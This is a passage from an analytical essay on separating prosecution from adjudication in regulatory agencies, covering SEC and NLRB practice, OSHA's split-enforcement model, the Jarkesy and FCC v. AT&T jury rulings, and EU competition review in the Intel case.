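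Approval can matter even when the agency's heads almost never refuse it, because the staff may not propose cases they expect the heads to reject. Asimow asked his interviewees whether prosecutors would choose different cases if they needed no approval. All eight from the SEC said yes, and most interviewees thought the staff would be more aggressive. These answers are weak evidence of the effect's size, but they come from people who had watched the choices being made.

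The check works much less well on cases the staff drop, since the heads may never hear of them. Asimow gives one example of the heads correcting too little prosecution. In 2022 the FTC's commissioners voted, against their staff's advice, to try to stop Meta, the owner of Facebook, from buying the virtual-reality company Within. A federal judge refused to block the purchase in January 2023, and the FTC gave up. The commissioners had imposed their own priorities, but the staff may have judged the case better.

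Asimow weighs all this against the risk of confirmation bias, which he thinks is smaller than critics believe and can work in both directions. A commissioner who voted against a charge may be reluctant to find the company guilty, because that would suggest the earlier vote was wrong. Approving charges also takes time. SEC interviewees estimated that cases, including settlements, took up at least 40% of a commissioner's working hours, which left less time for writing rules or studying the hearing record before a final decision.

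His conclusion that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on how much he values control over prosecutors. Someone who cares most about the accused might agree with him that politically accountable officials should approve charges, but still ask why those officials must also judge the cases.

### Reducing the double role

Most of Asimow's remedies keep the commissioners in both roles. He recommends that every agency let a company respond in writing before the vote, as the SEC does, so that the agency's heads hear more than one side. He opposes the FTC's practice of letting the company's lawyers meet each commissioner separately. These meetings give commissioners still more information that may never appear in the record. Peer review, in which staff periodically re-examine a sample of past charging decisions, could also catch cases that the agency should have brought.

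A group of lawyers led by William Scherman proposed separating prosecutors from commissioners earlier in a case at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Once the staff had decided to recommend a charge, any discussion of it with the commissioners would have to be on the record and open to the company. Most of Asimow's interviewees opposed this, because prosecutors would stop admitting the weak points of a case if the company was listening. Their objection is reasonable, but commissioners who have heard a frank account of the prosecution's case also most need distance from it later.

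Delegation would reduce the number of cases the heads see twice. The 1941 committee suggested letting staff issue charges that merely apply settled law. The Federal Communications Commission lets its staff propose penalties of up to $100,000 against telephone companies and other common carriers, and up to $25,000 against anyone else. Interviewees objected that it is hard to tell in advance which cases are routine.

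Andrew Vollmer, a former SEC lawyer, would disqualify any commissioner who voted for a charge from judging it. Asimow replies that commissioners would have to choose between two important powers. When he asked former agency heads which they would give up, some said charging and others said judging. He also warns that disqualifications might leave an agency with too few members to decide a case. He says in one place that this would happen "frequently", but in another that it would not, because commissioners leave so quickly. If high turnover makes bias rare, as he argues elsewhere, it should also mean that disqualification causes fairly little disruption.

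Asimow mentions another option but does not develop it. The heads could hand final decisions to a review board, as the Environmental Protection Agency does, and take back only the cases that raise important policy questions. They would keep control over charging and give up most judging, but they would still judge the cases they cared about most, where they might also be most attached to the charge.

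### The Labor Board's independent General Counsel

The National Labor Relations Board has gone further than this since 1947. Its General Counsel, whom the president appoints separately and the Senate confirms, alone decides whether to issue a complaint against an employer or union. The five Board members, who judge the case later, have no say in that decision.

A worker, union or employer first files a charge with a regional office. In the 2021 financial year, the Board received 15,081 charges and found merit in about a third. Most of those settled, and the regional offices issued 678 complaints. The Board decided only 136 contested cases. Its five members could not have studied every charge, so having regional offices screen them keeps the Board's workload manageable as well as satisfying its critics. If a regional office refuses to act, the person or group that filed the charge can appeal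 only to a section of the General Counsel's own office.

The separation is incomplete when the General Counsel wants a court order to stop a violation immediately. The General Counsel may want one if the violation could do damage that a later ruling cannot repair, such as breaking up a campaign to form a union. The Board members must approve the request, and may then judge the same case. Asimow's interviewees doubted that this caused serious bias, because the request contains little of the evidence and the Board later sees a full record that includes testimony from the other side's witnesses.

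The main drawback is conflict between the two offices. After a change of president, the Board may have a new majority while the old General Counsel stays on. A General Counsel who dislikes the Board's reading of the law can decline to bring cases in which the Board would apply it, and one who wants to change the law can keep bringing cases the Board would rather not hear. Because most cases settle, the General Counsel's view often prevails without any ruling. The two have also quarrelled over budget cuts, hiring and a new computer system, and the General Counsel may have to defend in court a Board decision he opposes.

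Few of Asimow's interviewees wanted other agencies to copy this model, but many had run agencies that approve their own charges, so they had reason to value that power. It is also unclear what the accused gain from the separation, since Posner's counts showed no clear change in how often the Board dismissed cases. The General Counsel is independent of the Board but not of the president. In 2021, President Biden dismissed Peter Robb, the General Counsel he had inherited, when Robb refused to resign.

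### What the Constitution requires

The Supreme Court strictly enforced the separation of functions required by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950). An immigration inspector had heard the government's case for deporting Wong, a Chinese seaman who had overstayed his shore leave. The inspector had not investigated Wong, but inspectors took turns investigating and judging cases, so an inspector could judge a colleague's case and later have that colleague judge one of his. The Court ruled that the Act applies when the Constitution requires a hearing, as well as when a statute does, and that the deportation procedure violated it.

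Congress exempted deportation hearings from the Act later that year, and in 1955 the Court accepted the substitute procedure that Congress had since created. *Wong Yang Sung* was therefore a generous reading of a statute that Congress remained free to change.

*Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) was a constitutional challenge to combining these functions. Wisconsin's medical examining board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions, and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the hearing because the board would be judging its own accusations. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It presumed that the board's members were honest and held that a challenger must show more than a combination of roles, such as particular facts suggesting that the members had already made up their minds. The members could find probable cause and still decide for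 the doctor after hearing all the evidence.

The Court supported this by pointing out that judges routinely approve arrest warrants and later preside at trial. The Swedish experiment with judges gives some reason to doubt that comparison. *Withrow* also sets a more lenient standard for agencies than *De Cubber* set for Belgium's courts, since the European court did not require signs of actual prejudgement to find a breach.

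In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that there is an unacceptable risk of bias when a judge earlier had significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision in the case. As Philadelphia's chief prosecutor in the 1980s, Ronald Castille had approved a subordinate's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Decades later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania's supreme court, he refused to step aside and joined the court's decision to reinstate Williams's death sentence.

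Vollmer argues that SEC commissioners are in the same position as Castille, since they read a memorandum from their staff, approve the accusation and later judge it. Asimow calls the conduct in *Williams* a shocking breach of judicial ethics that is unlikely to recur, whereas commissioners do this routinely and Congress has allowed it. The Pennsylvania court could have decided the case without Castille, but an agency could not decide a case if all its heads had to withdraw. A ruling that adopted Vollmer's view would also disrupt licensing bodies across the country.

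Of these arguments, the one about disruption is probably the best predictor of what courts will do, but it has little bearing on whether the process is fair. The argument from necessity covers only cases where too few commissioners remain, and a single commissioner out of five could usually step aside, as Castille could have. Federal courts have nevertheless consistently rejected challenges based only on an agency's overlapping functions.

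### Is combining functions unlawful in itself?

Some judges and scholars object more broadly that the Constitution forbids one official or agency to hold more than one of the legislative, executive and judicial powers, whether or not anyone was biased. They often cite James Madison's warning in *The Federalist* No. 47 that the accumulation of all three "in the same hands" is the definition of tyranny. Justices Antonin Scalia and Neil Gorsuch used this idea to attack rules that made courts defer to agencies, and Chief Justice John Roberts has expressed general support for it. If courts applied it fully, section 554(d) would not save an agency that combines these functions, because the section separates employees but leaves the powers with the same commissioners.

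Herz and Stack reply in *The False Allure of the Anti-Accumulation Principle* that the Constitution divides power among three branches and leaves the internal arrangement of each mostly to Congress and to the branch itself. The Constitution has some specific rules, such as requiring Congress to have two houses, but it has no general ban on combining functions. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a unanimous Supreme Court said that the separation of powers does not govern how authority is divided within a branch.

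Herz and Stack also think that Madison's admirers have misread him. Madison was defending the proposed Constitution against critics who complained that it mixed the powers of the branches, and he argued that they had misunderstood the maxim that those powers should be separate. He warned against one branch exercising the whole power of another. In their view, an agency does not come close to that, because Congress, the president and the courts can all check it.

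This seems a good answer to the claim that accumulation is unlawful in itself, but it doesn't answer the factory owner's complaint. He wants to know whether the people judging him are impartial, and courts may be able to do little about that until he appeals. Herz and Stack accept that such complaints can be valid but say they should be treated as due process claims. The owner would then have to overcome the presumption in *Withrow* that his judges are honest.

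Their criticism also applies to defenders of agencies who borrow the language of separation of powers. Jon Michaels, for example, describes political appointees, career staff and the public as rivals that check one another inside government. Asimow uses Michaels's idea to support having agency heads approve charges. This is consistent if he treats the idea as advice about good management rather than as constitutional law.

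### How the SEC's wall failed

Internal separation depends on routine office systems as well as legal rules, and at the SEC those systems failed for years. The SEC's *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications* (April 2022) disclosed that support staff in the Division of Enforcement had been able to open the Adjudication Group's confidential memoranda, in which the commissioners' legal advisers recommend how to decide a case. The support staff had emailed some to one another and loaded many into a database that every investigator and prosecutor could search.

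This happened because clerks were collecting all of their division's own recommendations to the commissioners, and the office that stored them had not restricted access to the Adjudication Group's files. The clerks collected both kinds without noticing the difference. Besides the cases of Jarkesy and Michelle Cochran, an accountant, the SEC (2023) later identified 28 pending cases in which the clerks had opened a memorandum about that particular case. In another 61, they had opened only memoranda about procedural steps that applied to many cases at once.

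In 1946 Congress had in mind the danger of prosecutors advising on the decision, which section 554(d) forbids. The danger here was slightly different, because prosecutors could have read the advice that others gave. A prosecutor who knew which argument worried the commissioners' advisers could have addressed it in the next brief, while the accused had to guess which argument that was.

The SEC found no evidence that this had happened. Of the nine memoranda loaded into Jarkesy's file, a clerk circulated eight on or after the day the commissioners issued the matching order, and the ninth one day before. In 23 of the 28 other cases, prosecutors filed nothing between a clerk's first access and the commissioners' vote. In the remaining five, their filings concerned something else. The timing is better evidence than the prosecutors' denials in interviews because it does not depend on anyone's honesty.

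The failure involved a lawyer as well as clerks. In New York, support staff sent several memoranda to a lawyer who supervised prosecutors and asked whether to file them in a local database. In two instances, the supervisor told them to do so. The supervisor received all the memoranda after the commissioners had voted, and the SEC found no sign that he or she passed them on or acted on them. Still, an experienced lawyer saw adjudication documents between February 2019 and August 2020, and the access continued.

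The review covered more than 250 interviews, 500,000 pages of emails and attachments, and 25 million rows of access logs. But SEC employees from another division carried it out under the supervision of the general counsel, whose office includes the Adjudication Group and hired the outside consultants who helped. The SEC had informed its inspector general, who could have led a more independent inquiry. After the 2022 disclosure, the Cato Institute complained that the agency had absolved itself without explaining why the clerks had accessed the files. The SEC explained this in its 2023 statement, but the objection remained that it had again investigated and judged a case in which it was a party.

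The SEC restricted access to the files and, in June 2023, dropped many cases. Morgan and Zaccaro (2023), in *42 Dropped Cases, 48 Lifted Bars, One Big 'Disaster'*, count 42 dropped cases, many of them against small investment advisers, and say the SEC also lifted professional bars on 48 people. Both are former SEC trial lawyers who run a group that campaigns for investors' choice, and they attribute the dismissals to the failed separation of functions. The dropped cases included Cochran's, seven years after the SEC had charged her. Jarkesy's continued because the government had already asked the Supreme Court to hear it.

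## Moving the judgement to a separate tribunal or court

Prosecutors' clerks at the SEC could open the commissioners' confidential advice because both groups worked for the same agency and shared its computer systems. A legislature can remove that risk by giving the judgement to another institution. The US Congress did this for workplace safety in 1970 by setting up a separate commission to judge the cases. Since 2024, the Supreme Court has also required a jury for some penalties. The European Commission still decides its own competition cases, and companies rely on the courts to correct its decisions afterwards.

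### Why workplace safety has its own judges

When Congress was drafting the Occupational Safety and Health Act, unions wanted the Department of Labor to write the safety standards, inspect workplaces, prosecute employers and judge the cases, according to Mintz (1998) in *Administrative Separation of Functions*. Business groups accepted the department as inspector and prosecutor, but wanted one independent board to write the standards and another to judge the cases. The unions replied that a separate standards board would cripple policy and make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

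Senator Jacob Javits proposed the compromise that became law, known as the split-enforcement model. A new agency in the Department of Labor, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), writes the standards, inspects and prosecutes. The separate Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission judges the cases. The president appoints its three members, and the Senate confirms them. Javits argued that an independent panel would be faster and closer to traditional ideas of due process. He added that a busy Secretary of Labor would have to delegate the judging anyway, to officials who would not be independent.

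If the factory with the unguarded press were in Ohio, an OSHA inspector would visit and OSHA would issue a citation, a written charge that sets a deadline for the repair and may propose a penalty. The owner has fifteen working days to contest it. If he does, an administrative law judge employed by the review commission hears both sides. The commissioners may then review the judge's decision, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court. The workers can take part in the hearing, but in a challenge of their own they can contest only the repair deadline, not a penalty they think is too low.

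### Who decides what a safety rule means?

Congress did not say whether OSHA or the review commission had the final say on what the law meant, and the two argued about it for twenty years. In one dispute, OSHA had charged the Cuyahoga Valley Railway and then wanted to withdraw the charge, partly because it had concluded that it had no authority over the railway's working conditions. A union objected, and the commission told its judge to consider the objection. In 1985 the Supreme Court sided with OSHA, reasoning that withdrawing a charge is a prosecutor's decision and that a commission able to continue a case against the prosecutor's wishes would be prosecuting as well as judging. The ruling kept prosecution separate from judgement, but it left workers with no independent body to turn to when OSHA withdraws a charge.

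The larger dispute was over interpretation. OSHA charged CF&I Steel under its coke oven standard, which required employers to run a respiratory protection programme. OSHA read this as a duty to ensure that workers' respirators fitted. The review commission read it as a duty only to train workers in using them, and dismissed the charge. An appeals court deferred to the commission because the commission was the body that judged.

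In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. OSHA had written the standard and, as the prosecutor, saw many more problems under it than the commission did. Congress had also rejected a separate standards board so that one official would answer for both writing the rules and enforcing them. The commission had no power to make rules, so the Court concluded that Congress meant it to find facts and apply the standards, much as an ordinary court does when it reviews an agency. Courts must therefore accept OSHA's reading if it is reasonable, even if OSHA first announces it in a citation, but they need not accept one that its lawyers first offer on appeal.

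This settlement narrowed what employers had won in 1970. An independent judge still decides whether the factory owner's guard was missing, but the agency accusing him largely decides what "guarded" means. The agency's reading must be reasonable, and the Court acknowledged that an employer may be able to complain of unfair notice if he first learns of it from the charge. Mintz defends the result, arguing that dividing the power to make policy would leave employers and workers unsure which agency to follow. He was the Labor Department's associate solicitor for occupational safety from 1970 to 1982, so he was on OSHA's side during most of these disputes.

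The dispute continued after *Martin*. When an explosion at an Arcadian Corporation fertiliser plant injured 87 workers, OSHA charged the company with 87 separate violations of the general duty to keep a workplace free of serious hazards, at $50,000 each. In 1995 the review commission refused to count each worker separately. It held that *Martin* applied only to OSHA's readings of its own standards, not to its readings of the Act. An appeals court upheld the result on the narrower ground that the Act clearly ruled out OSHA's reading. Mintz thought the commission's reasoning was wrong, because courts then deferred to agencies on statutes as well. The Supreme Court has since moved towards the commission's position. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) it limited deference to an agency's reading of its own rules to cases of genuine ambiguity, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it ended the general practice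 of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes. The prosecutor's advantage is therefore smaller than it was in 1991.

### Mines, pilots and a study without a verdict

Congress used the same model for mines in 1977 but divided the powers more clearly. The Senate committee's report said that both the new mine-safety commission and the courts should give weight to the Labor Department's interpretations. The Act itself required the commission's approval before the department could settle a contested penalty. Congress thus gave the department, as prosecutor, more influence than the commission over what the rules meant, but let the commission block lenient settlements, which the workplace commission cannot do.

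Johnson's *The Split-Enforcement Model* compared the two systems for the Administrative Conference. The resulting recommendation, ACUS's *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986), reports that the study could not establish whether separate commissions judge more fairly than combined agencies. The Conference called fairness important but subjective and impossible to quantify, and it took no position on which model was better. It found that the vagueness of the 1970 Act had caused needless conflict, which the mine law had largely avoided. It advised Congress to name the agency responsible for policy, and to require the judging agency to follow the policy agency's reading of its own standards unless that reading was arbitrary or unlawful.

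Congress took a similar approach to aviation, but only for some defendants. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) charges pilots and airlines with safety violations. In 1992 Congress let it keep judging most penalty cases, because a House committee had found no evidence of unfairness and refused to act on "perceptions of unfairness" alone. But the FAA also employs air traffic controllers, and a ruling in favour of a pilot who blames a controller for an incident could expose the agency to a lawsuit. Congress therefore sent penalty cases against pilots and flight engineers, and for consistency those against mechanics, to the National Transportation Safety Board, which already heard appeals over revoked licences. Congress told the Board to follow the FAA's interpretations unless they were arbitrary or unlawful, but removed that instruction in 2012 after pilots complained that the Board deferred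 too much.

A separate tribunal can also have already taken a position on the case. *The Combination of Functions in Administrative Actions* (Rotunda, 1971) describes an earlier aviation case in which the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated a crash and published a report blaming the pilot. Two days later a hearing examiner also found the pilot at fault, and the Board then upheld the suspension of his licence. A federal appeals court found no breach of due process. Having someone else bring the charge would have helped the pilot little, because the Board's members had already publicly blamed him.

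### A commission without a quorum

A small separate tribunal can stop working if politicians do not fill its seats. The workplace commission needs a quorum of two of its three members to decide a case. By March 2025 it had lacked one for nearly two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unheard Worker Safety Appeals Loom If Review Panel Goes Dark* (2025). Its only remaining member's term ended that April. The Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare in October 2025, and he became chairman in November. The Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists another nominee, Michael Doyle, on the agenda for 18 November 2026. If Snare is still the only member, Doyle's confirmation would restore the quorum.

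The commission's administrative law judges keep working in the meantime. Mondaq's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* explains that a judge's decision becomes final unless a commissioner directs a review within thirty days. One commissioner can direct a review but cannot decide the case alone, so the case remains undecided. In late September 2026 the commission announced one such review of a judge's decision about a worksite in Barneveld, New York.

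Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) reported 31 waiting cases, some dating back to 2017. While a case is under review, the employer does not have to pay the fine or make the safety changes. The factory owner could lose before the judge, ask for review and leave the press unguarded until the Senate confirmed another commissioner. An employer who believes the judge was wrong also has to wait for the accusation to be resolved.

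Cases are also delayed below the top, at the judges' stage. Investigate Midwest's analysis of hundreds of appeals found that this stage has lengthened from less than eighteen months in 2015 to over two years, even though the number of cases before the judges fell by more than half. Javits's prediction that a separate panel would be quicker now looks wrong, although nobody knows how long the Labor Department would have taken to judge the same cases.

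The mine-safety commission has had similar trouble. In May 2026 the administration dismissed one of its members, Moshe Marvit, closed its Pittsburgh office and cut dozens of staff. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that the dismissal would leave it without a quorum in August, when two other terms expired. A president can stop such a commission from deciding cases even without the power to direct its decisions. A combined agency can also lose its quorum, but its rule-making and prosecutions then stop as well, which gives politicians more reason to fill the seats.

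### Texas and its shared judges

A state with dozens of small licensing boards cannot afford a separate commission for each, but the boards can share a panel of judges. California created a central panel in 1945, and many other states have followed. In Texas, the State Office of Administrative Hearings, set up in 1991, employs the judges and assigns them to hear cases for many agencies, including those that regulate nursing and electricity. A judge who rules against the nursing board therefore does not depend on that board for her job.

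In most of these cases the Texas judge writes a proposed decision and the agency issues the final order. The agency can change the judge's findings only on grounds listed in the statute, such as a misapplication of the law or of the agency's written policies, and it must explain each change in writing. A board that approved the charge can therefore correct the judge on policy but cannot simply reweigh the evidence. This division resembles the one in *Martin*, but without a second set of commissioners.

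Sharing judges also evens out the workload, since one board may have few cases in a month when another has many. But judges who hear cases on subjects as different as nursing and electricity know less about each and will rely more on the agency's experts, although the office can reduce this by letting its judges specialise. Some political influence also remains, because the governor appoints the chief judge for only two years at a time.

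### *SEC v. Jarkesy* and the right to a jury

The judges in all these tribunals still work for the executive branch. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that some cases must be heard outside it. The SEC's commissioners had imposed a civil penalty of $300,000 on George Jarkesy for misleading investors. The Court held that he was entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trial in "Suits at common law", the kind of case English courts of law heard when the amendment was adopted in 1791.

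The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) summarises the two steps of the Court's reasoning. The Court first asked whether the SEC's claim was legal in nature, and gave most weight to the remedy. A civil penalty is meant to punish and deter, while an order to return money restores what someone lost. Historically, only courts of law imposed such punishments, so the penalty nearly settled the question. The resemblance between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed that the claim was legal.

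Second, the Court considered the exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may assign to an agency without a jury. The Court has never fully defined these rights, but its examples include taxes, immigration, public benefits and patents. It refused to extend the exception to a claim so close to ordinary fraud.

In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court had let the workplace safety commission rule on penalties without a jury because Congress had created safety duties unknown to the common law. The majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished that case and did not overrule it. A charge about a missing press guard can therefore probably still go to the commission, while a charge that the owner deceived his investors needs a jury if the government wants a penalty. Many claims fall between these two. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that a case about farm workers' pay and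 conditions belonged in the courts because it resembled a breach of contract, but it let the FAA judge a violation of its rules on shipping hazardous goods.

Since *Jarkesy*, the SEC has had to sue in federal court when it seeks penalties for fraud. Its staff still investigate and its commissioners still approve the charge, but a judge and jury independent of the SEC decide the case. The Court did not rule that the commissioners were biased or that combining functions is unlawful, and the SEC can still judge cases in which it seeks no penalty, such as those that end in a professional ban. The effect on results may be modest, since Velikonja found that the SEC won almost as often in court as before its own judges. The effect on procedure is larger, because a defendant in court has wider rights to demand documents and question witnesses before trial, and both sides usually pay more.

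Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling threatened more than 200 statutes under which agencies impose penalties. The Court's next major case on the subject suggests some of those statutes are less at risk than she feared.

### An FCC fine that nobody has to pay yet

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined four mobile phone companies for failing to protect their customers' location data, which they had sold to other businesses through intermediaries. It fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. The FCC had sent each company a notice of the alleged violations, read its written answer and then issued an order finding it liable. AT&T and Verizon paid and appealed. One appeals court cancelled AT&T's fine because the FCC had decided the facts and the company's guilt without a jury. Another upheld Verizon's fine because the company could have refused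 to pay and waited for a trial.

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court resolved the conflict in the FCC's favour by eight votes to one. It held that the Seventh Amendment requires a jury before anyone conclusively settles a party's legal obligations, but not at any particular stage. An FCC order of this kind does not settle those obligations. If a company does not pay, the FCC cannot seize its money, charge interest or hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The Department of Justice must sue within five years to make the company pay, and the jury can ignore everything the FCC found. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the SEC could have taken the money from the defendant's wages or tax refund.

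The companies objected that the statute describes the FCC as "imposing" a penalty, and that a business cannot comfortably defy its main regulator while the public believes it has broken the law. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that any preliminary accusation can damage a reputation, and that such damage has never created a right to a jury. Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed about the Seventh Amendment but would have returned the companies' money, because they honestly believed they had to pay it.

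The Court upheld the FCC's procedure by treating its order, in effect, as a charge. The commissioners may write the order like a verdict, but it binds only a company that chooses to pay. That company can still go to an appeals court, which decides questions of law for itself but largely accepts the FCC's findings of fact. A company that wants a jury must refuse to pay and wait to be sued, which may never happen.

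The Congressional Research Service thinks more companies may now refuse. That would give the Department of Justice more control over which FCC cases proceed, though some commentators think the extra work will be small. At least eleven other statutes have similar procedures, including one the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission uses for hydropower dams, and the ruling probably protects many of them. Congress could copy the design elsewhere or let agencies bring their own suits. Some members have proposed letting the accused choose between the agency's judge, who is cheaper and usually quicker, and a federal court. The ruling lends that idea some support, because a person who freely picks the agency has chosen to give up the jury.

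### From a raid on Intel to the Court of Justice

Rotunda suggested in 1971 that courts should examine an agency's findings especially closely if the agency both accuses and judges. He thought European courts did this but American courts failed to. The European Commission's competition cases are a test of how well such review works, and its case against the chipmaker Intel shows the whole process.

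In 2000 Intel's rival AMD complained that Intel was shutting it out of the market. In July 2005 officials from the Commission's competition department inspected the offices of Intel and several computer makers. These officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and the Commission can fine a company that obstructs them. Two years later the Commission sent Intel a statement of objections, the formal charge. Intel could then read the Commission's file, except for confidential and internal papers, and answer in writing.

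Intel also had an oral hearing, in March 2008, and a hearing officer presided, as in all such cases. The Commission created this post in 1982 after companies complained that the officials who had built a case were also running the hearing. The officer reports to the commissioner for competition and stands outside the competition department. She settles disputes over access to documents and deadlines, and reports on whether the company could exercise its rights of defence. She does not decide whether the company broke the law. The officials who investigated draft that decision, and the Commission's lawyers and economists check their work. A committee of national competition authorities gives an opinion. The commissioners, one from each member state, then adopt the decision together, though hardly any of them will have attended the hearing.

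In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion. It found that Intel had given computer makers rebates for buying almost all their processors from it, and had paid some of them to delay or cancel products with AMD chips. Such fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The hearing officer can supervise access only to what is in the file. In 2006 the Commission's investigators met a senior Dell executive without making a proper record, and Intel argued that he might have said something in its favour. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, later agreed that the Commission should have recorded the interview, but found that this failure did not by itself justify cancelling the decision.

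Intel appealed to the General Court, the EU court that first hears such cases, which upheld the fine in 2014. In 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower court had not examined Intel's criticism of the Commission's economic analysis. In 2022 the General Court found that analysis flawed and cancelled the whole fine, and in October 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed the ruling. The Commission had meanwhile imposed a new fine of about €376 million for the payments to delay AMD products. The General Court cut that fine to about €237 million in December 2025.

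Intel's case shows that the courts can examine complicated economic evidence and reject it, but that doing so can take a long time. The investigation lasted less than four years from the inspections to the first fine, and the argument over that fine lasted another fifteen.

### How much review is enough?

The EU courts review whether the Commission's finding of a violation was lawful, including its facts and reasoning, and they can cancel the decision but not write a new one. They have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so they can raise it, lower it or set their own figure, as the General Court did for Intel. EU law gives them the same power over the fines that the Commission can impose on providers of general-purpose AI models. Whether these powers together amount to full-jurisdiction review depends mostly on how thoroughly the judges check the facts.

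The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar system in *Menarini* (2011). Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a maker of diabetes tests, €6 million for fixing prices. The European court treated the fine as criminal under the right to a fair trial, because it was heavy and meant to punish. But it held by six votes to one that an administrative body could impose the fine first, provided a court with full jurisdiction could review it. The Italian courts had checked the evidence and the authority's technical assessments and could have changed the fine, so the European court found no breach. The dissenting judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, argued that the Italian courts had reviewed only the legality of the decision and had not replaced the authority's judgement with their own.

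That dissent points to the main weakness of this approach, which is that a court may rarely use its power to re-examine facts. Ten weeks later, the Court of Justice ruled in *Chalkor* that EU judges may not use the Commission's discretion to justify avoiding a thorough review of the facts and law. But it accepted that the company must normally identify the errors itself so, unlike a jury in an FCC case, the General Court does not decide the case afresh.

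*Grande Stevens* (2014) concerned a later court that failed to make up for a regulator's unfair procedure. Italy's financial regulator had fined two companies and three men connected with the Agnelli family, the founders of Fiat, over a misleading press release. Separate offices of the regulator investigated the case and proposed the penalties, but they answered to the same president as the commission that decided it. The accused never saw the final report on which the commission relied, and had no public hearing. The Strasbourg court found that this procedure did not meet the standards of a fair trial. An appeal court in Turin had full power to correct these faults, but Italy lost because that court had not held a public hearing either.

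The outcome of *Dubus* (2009) depended on how the first decision was made. The French Banking Commission, which supervised banks and investment firms, had inspected the investment firm Dubus, opened proceedings against it and reprimanded it. French law treated the Commission as a court when it punished firms, and the higher court reviewed its decisions only on points of law. The Strasbourg court objected that the Commission's functions were not clearly separated, so the firm could reasonably believe that the same people had accused and judged it. The court did not object to one body having several functions. In 2010, France replaced the Commission with an authority that has a separate sanctions committee.

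France's Constitutional Council went further in July 2013. The telecoms regulator, then called ARCEP, had fined the cable company Numericable €5 million. Numericable could ask a court to re-examine the fine, which might have been enough for the European Court of Human Rights. But the official in charge of investigations worked under the regulator's chairman, who also sat on the board that imposed penalties. The Council ruled that the law must separate investigation and prosecution from judgement within the regulator itself, and it immediately removed the regulator's power to impose penalties.

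The government restored that power in 2014 by dividing the regulator's board in two. One group of members handles investigations and formal charges, and the other decides penalties. In the United States, section 554(d) does not require this separation among agency heads. France achieved it without creating a new institution, which weakens the argument that an agency cannot function unless its heads do both jobs. But a board of seven is easier to divide than the SEC's, which has five seats and often has vacancies.

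### Choosing between them

A legislature that cares most about independence should prefer an ordinary court. US federal judges keep their posts for life, and jurors serve for a single trial. Members of a specialised commission depend on politicians for appointment and sometimes for survival, and may have to accept the prosecutor's reading of the rules. Judges on the EU courts are as independent of the European Commission as US judges are of the SEC, but they start from a reasoned decision against the company, and the company has to show what is wrong with it.

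Expertise, however, is a reason to leave judgement with specialist bodies. The European Commission's economists and investigators help to write its decisions, and the workplace commission's judges hear almost only safety cases, while jurors may never have seen a metal press. Expertise matters less for deciding whether someone lied than for deciding whether a complicated rebate harms competition. That difference fits the line the Supreme Court drew in *Jarkesy* fairly well, although the Court based that line on history, not expertise.

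All three arrangements can be slow, but the delay burdens different people in each. Intel had to pay its fine or provide a guarantee while the courts argued. An Ohio factory owner doesn't have to pay or make repairs while his case is under review, so his workers bear the risk. A telephone company keeps its money while it waits for a jury. Legislators can change who bears the burden without moving the judgement. For example, they could require the factory owner to fit the guard while he contests the fine, and give him a quick hearing if he says the order would ruin him.

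A single deciding body is also the easiest way to get consistent decisions in similar cases, as long as it has a quorum. Without one, the workplace commission cannot resolve disagreements among its own judges. Juries in different cities can reach opposite results on similar facts and do not have to give reasons. The EU courts publish long reasons and have a single highest court, which eventually makes the law more predictable, but companies did not learn until 2017 how closely judges would examine the Commission's analysis of rebates like Intel's.

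Existing evidence does not show which arrangement convicts fewer innocent companies or frees fewer guilty ones. For small technical penalties, a divided board or a shared panel of judges probably gives most of the benefit at the lowest cost. A penalty that could destroy a business or a career justifies the cost of a court that examines the facts for itself, preferably before the accused has to pay.

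## When those who judge depend on others to enforce

If Intel had refused to pay its fine, officials in an EU country could have taken the money from its accounts. International bodies rarely have officials who can enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can find that a country has broken its nuclear commitments, and the judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC) can issue an arrest warrant for a president. But other governments must impose any sanctions or make the arrest. Most proposals for an international agreement on AI would also depend on governments for enforcement.

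### Why judges do not carry out their own orders

Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US Constitution in 1788, wrote that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive's help even to carry out their rulings. He thought this made them the least dangerous branch of government. A judge who commanded her own bailiffs could close a whole factory when the law let her stop only one of its machines, and she would then hear the owner's complaint about her own bailiffs. If she must instead give a written order to an official who answers to someone else, he needs the order to authorize what he does.

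When a court depends on an official to enforce its decisions, the official can refuse. Within a country, the court can hold him in contempt and his superiors can dismiss him if he does. Governments have no superiors, so a government that declines to enforce an international decision has something close to a veto. It can use that power to protect the guilty or to stop a mistaken decision from doing harm.

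### From the inspector to the Security Council

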